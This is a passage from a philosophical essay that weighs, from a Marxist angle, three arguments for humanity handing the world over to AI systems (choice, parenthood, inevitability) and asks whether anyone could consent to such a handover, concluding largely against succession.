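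This leaves the *chosen handover*, where people decide for themselves. Someone who cares only about self-government can object to that decision only because it would be humanity's last. To call it a mistake, a Marxist needs another reason to want human beings to continue, such as Cohen's conservatism or Noonan's view that people need one another. Cohen also held that justice always overrides his conservatism, so on his view attachment to humanity could never justify denying the machines what they were due.

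### Machines as children

The argument from parenthood has fewer steps.

1. People make AI systems, largely out of what people have written, so these systems are humanity's children.
2. Good parents don't try to control their children for ever, and they leave them what they have.
3. So humanity should let AI systems inherit the world.

Sutton relies on the second premise in a remark that *The Memetics of AI Successionism* quotes: "We don't treat our children as machines that must be controlled." But parents control small children closely. They keep a toddler away from the road without asking whether this respects her independence, and they loosen their control as she shows she can be trusted. They can also expect her to develop roughly the same feelings as other people, which nobody can assume about a new kind of mind.

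The philosopher John Danaher makes a better case for the first premise. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, he argues that creating them could make our lives more meaningful. One of his reasons concerns what he calls the collective afterlife, the human-like lives that go on after we die. A woman who plants an orchard at eighty is counting on somebody to pick the apples. If artificial offspring would care for the orchard and enjoy it, she has some reason to welcome them.

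But that is a reason to have artificial children, not to stop having biological ones. To reach the stronger conclusion, Shiller relies on Savulescu's principle that parents should choose, from the children they could have, the one likely to have the best life. He extends this to artificial children and concludes that people should prefer them. Savulescu's principle is controversial even for embryos. It also compares children one at a time, for parents who have already decided to have a child, so it doesn't imply that a whole population should stop having biological children.

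Suppose we accept the comparison anyway. Parents owe their children care, an education and, in time, their freedom, but they don't owe them the house. King Lear's mistake was to hand over his kingdom early in return for promises. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* points out that most people want their children to inherit the future. If AI systems are humanity's children, so are several billion living people, many of them still at school, and a gifted youngest child doesn't disinherit the others.

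The comparison to a child is weakest when a company owns the AI system. Anyone who really thought of the system as a daughter could not sell her time by the hour, make ten thousand copies of her or delete her when a better model came out. A company that does these things is treating the system as property, which cannot inherit anything. If machines still owned by the three companies bought up the farmland, the land would belong to the companies' shareholders. So a successionist who works for such a company has to accept either that the machines are products, and calling them heirs disguises who gains, or that they are children, and the company should give up owning them before anyone discusses what they should inherit.

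Ownership also obscures who the parents are. The engineers trained the system on the work of millions of translators, novelists and people arguing online. If writing that material makes someone a parent, the system has millions of parents, and a few engineers can't give up humanity's place on everyone's behalf. None of this would apply to machines that a free society had built together and never owned, like the ones in the Gdańsk shipyard. They might well be humanity's children in Danaher's sense, and people would owe them a good start in life and a place to live.

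### What nobody can stop

The last argument tries to make the others unnecessary.

1. Machines more capable than people will arrive whatever anybody does.
2. Beings that are more capable end up in control.
3. It is pointless to resist what nobody can prevent.
4. So people should accept succession, or help it along.

Some writers go further and see a purpose in the process. In an essay that Teslo quotes, Ginevra Lily Davis writes that "man evolved to mine the silicon".

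Marxists are in an awkward position because they have argued like this themselves. In *The Communist Manifesto*, Marx and Engels called the fall of the bourgeoisie and the victory of the workers "equally inevitable". In the preface to *Capital*, Marx wrote that a society can't skip the phases of its development but can "shorten and lessen the birth-pangs". Barnett and his co-authors offer a similar choice between hastening the AI revolution and waiting for it. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* lists communism among the ideologies that claimed to know where history was going and killed people on that basis.

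Marx wasn't consistent about this. The *Manifesto* also says that class struggles have sometimes ended in the "common ruin" of both sides, and in 1881 he told the Russian revolutionary Vera Zasulich that his account of how capitalism arose applied only to western Europe. A Marxist today can drop the idea of inevitability, as Althusser did when he denied that history has a goal.

Those who want to keep some of it can turn to Cohen again. In the 1980s he argued that when Marx called socialism inevitable, he meant that it would come because of what workers would do, not regardless of what they did. A strong army may be certain to win, but only because its soldiers will fight, whereas an eclipse will happen whatever anyone does. Superintelligence is like the army's victory, because it depends on what people do. The engineer who told Teslo that "we cannot stop at this point" was building it at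 the time, and his work helped make the forecast likely to come true.

No single engineer could stop AI development by resigning, just as no single generous factory owner could keep wages up. But Marxists have always thought that people could escape such traps by acting together, and they can consistently say the same about AI. They would contradict themselves, though, if they insisted that only a revolution could slow the companies down, saw no revolution coming, and still objected when successionists called the outcome inevitable.

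People have held back some technologies. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and many countries have skilled laboratories, but nobody is known to have cloned a human being in the decades since. This is modest evidence that people could hold back AI, because human cloning never had the potential for profit or military power that AI has.

Even if the forecast is true, the result is no less of a loss. Cohen's own theory is wrong about this if Bader has read it correctly. On that reading, we have no grounds to regret losing something that will be replaced whatever we do, because its replacement was always going to exist as well. Yet the people of Capel Celyn mourned their village after Parliament had settled the matter, and it would be strange to tell them they were mistaken. Cohen came to think that belief in inevitability had also damaged socialism, because Marxists who were sure that equality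 was coming had spent too little time working out why it would be right. Successionists who rely on inevitability also spend too little time working out why succession would be right.

### Who could say yes?

Shiller doesn't want to force replacement on people, and Sutton wants the change to be voluntary. A voluntary replacement would require someone who can consent on humanity's behalf.

At present the companies have nothing like consent. In *Building an unpopular world* (2026), Teslo reports that when the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked slightly more than 2,000 Americans about Silicon Valley's ideas of an AI utopia, they didn't find them desirable. She also describes an interview with Tao Lin, a researcher at Anthropic, who expects AI to make nearly everyone permanently unemployable and dependent on welfare. Lin agreed that people should be angry with him and everyone else developing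 AI, then explained why this needn't worry him: "We live in a bubble. I won't meet those people." But an opinion poll only shows that people don't consent now, and they might change their minds.

Perhaps no vote would be necessary. If every couple freely decided to have no children, humanity would end without anyone being overruled. In practice, though, each couple's decision would affect the rest. As schools and maternity wards closed, those who still wanted children would find it harder to raise them, and their children would have hardly anyone to marry.

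A majority vote is no better. Most of Parliament supported the reservoir, and the villagers still lost their homes. A majority may raise taxes on a minority that voted against the increase, but few people think it may vote the minority's descendants out of existence. That leaves unanimity, which billions of people have never reached on any question. Shiller's small communities would remove the need for it, because dissenters could go on living there. But then humanity would not have died out. It would live in reserves on the machines' planet, and its safety would depend on their goodwill, much as under *rule by machines*.

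*The Memetics of AI Successionism* adds that people today have no right to decide for all the humans who might live later, and that extinction would betray the ancestors who struggled to get us here. These are weaker points. Humans who never exist can't complain, and neither can machines that are never built, so anyone who uses that reply against Shiller can't appeal to unborn humans here. And our ancestors wanted many things we feel no duty to carry out, such as suppressing one another's religions. A stronger objection is that nobody could reverse the decision. People accept losing elections partly because another one will follow, which wouldn't be true after a complete handover.

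Marxists also doubt whether a society divided into classes could consent at all. Nobody threatened the seamstress with violence to make her sign her contract, but she would have gone hungry if she had refused. Suppose that machines have taken her job and everybody else's, and the three companies hold a referendum. If people vote yes, they will receive a comfortable income for life, and the machines will run the country. If they vote no, the companies promise nothing. Even a large majority for yes would be no better evidence of consent than her signature was, because the voters would also risk going hungry if they refused.

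Taken too far, this doubt would discredit every vote ever held in a class society. British workers elected the government that founded the National Health Service while other people owned the mines and most of the newspapers, and hardly any socialist thinks their votes didn't count. But voters could remove that government, and did in 1951. A permanent handover would have to meet stricter conditions because people couldn't undo it. Before they could authorise it, they would need an income that didn't depend on their answer, honest information from someone other than the machines' owners, and more than one chance to refuse. A society with strong unions and a generous welfare state might meet some of these conditions, but it is hard to see how any society could meet them all while a few companies owned the machines that everyone depended on for a living.

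A successionist might object that refusal needs consent too, because if people delay AI, some of those who are ill now will die waiting for cures it might have found. That would be a real loss, and it is a good argument for using AI in medicine but a poor one for handing over the world. People couldn't reverse a handover, whereas they could refuse now and still agree to one in fifty years.

The classless society of the *chosen handover* meets most of these conditions. Suppose that when the long debate ends, a twenty-year-old woman still wants to have children and for them to have human neighbours. The others can decide not to have children, but they can't consent for her. If the machines are as kind as everyone believes, they will leave her and anyone who joins her enough land and power to live on, and a say in what happens to it.
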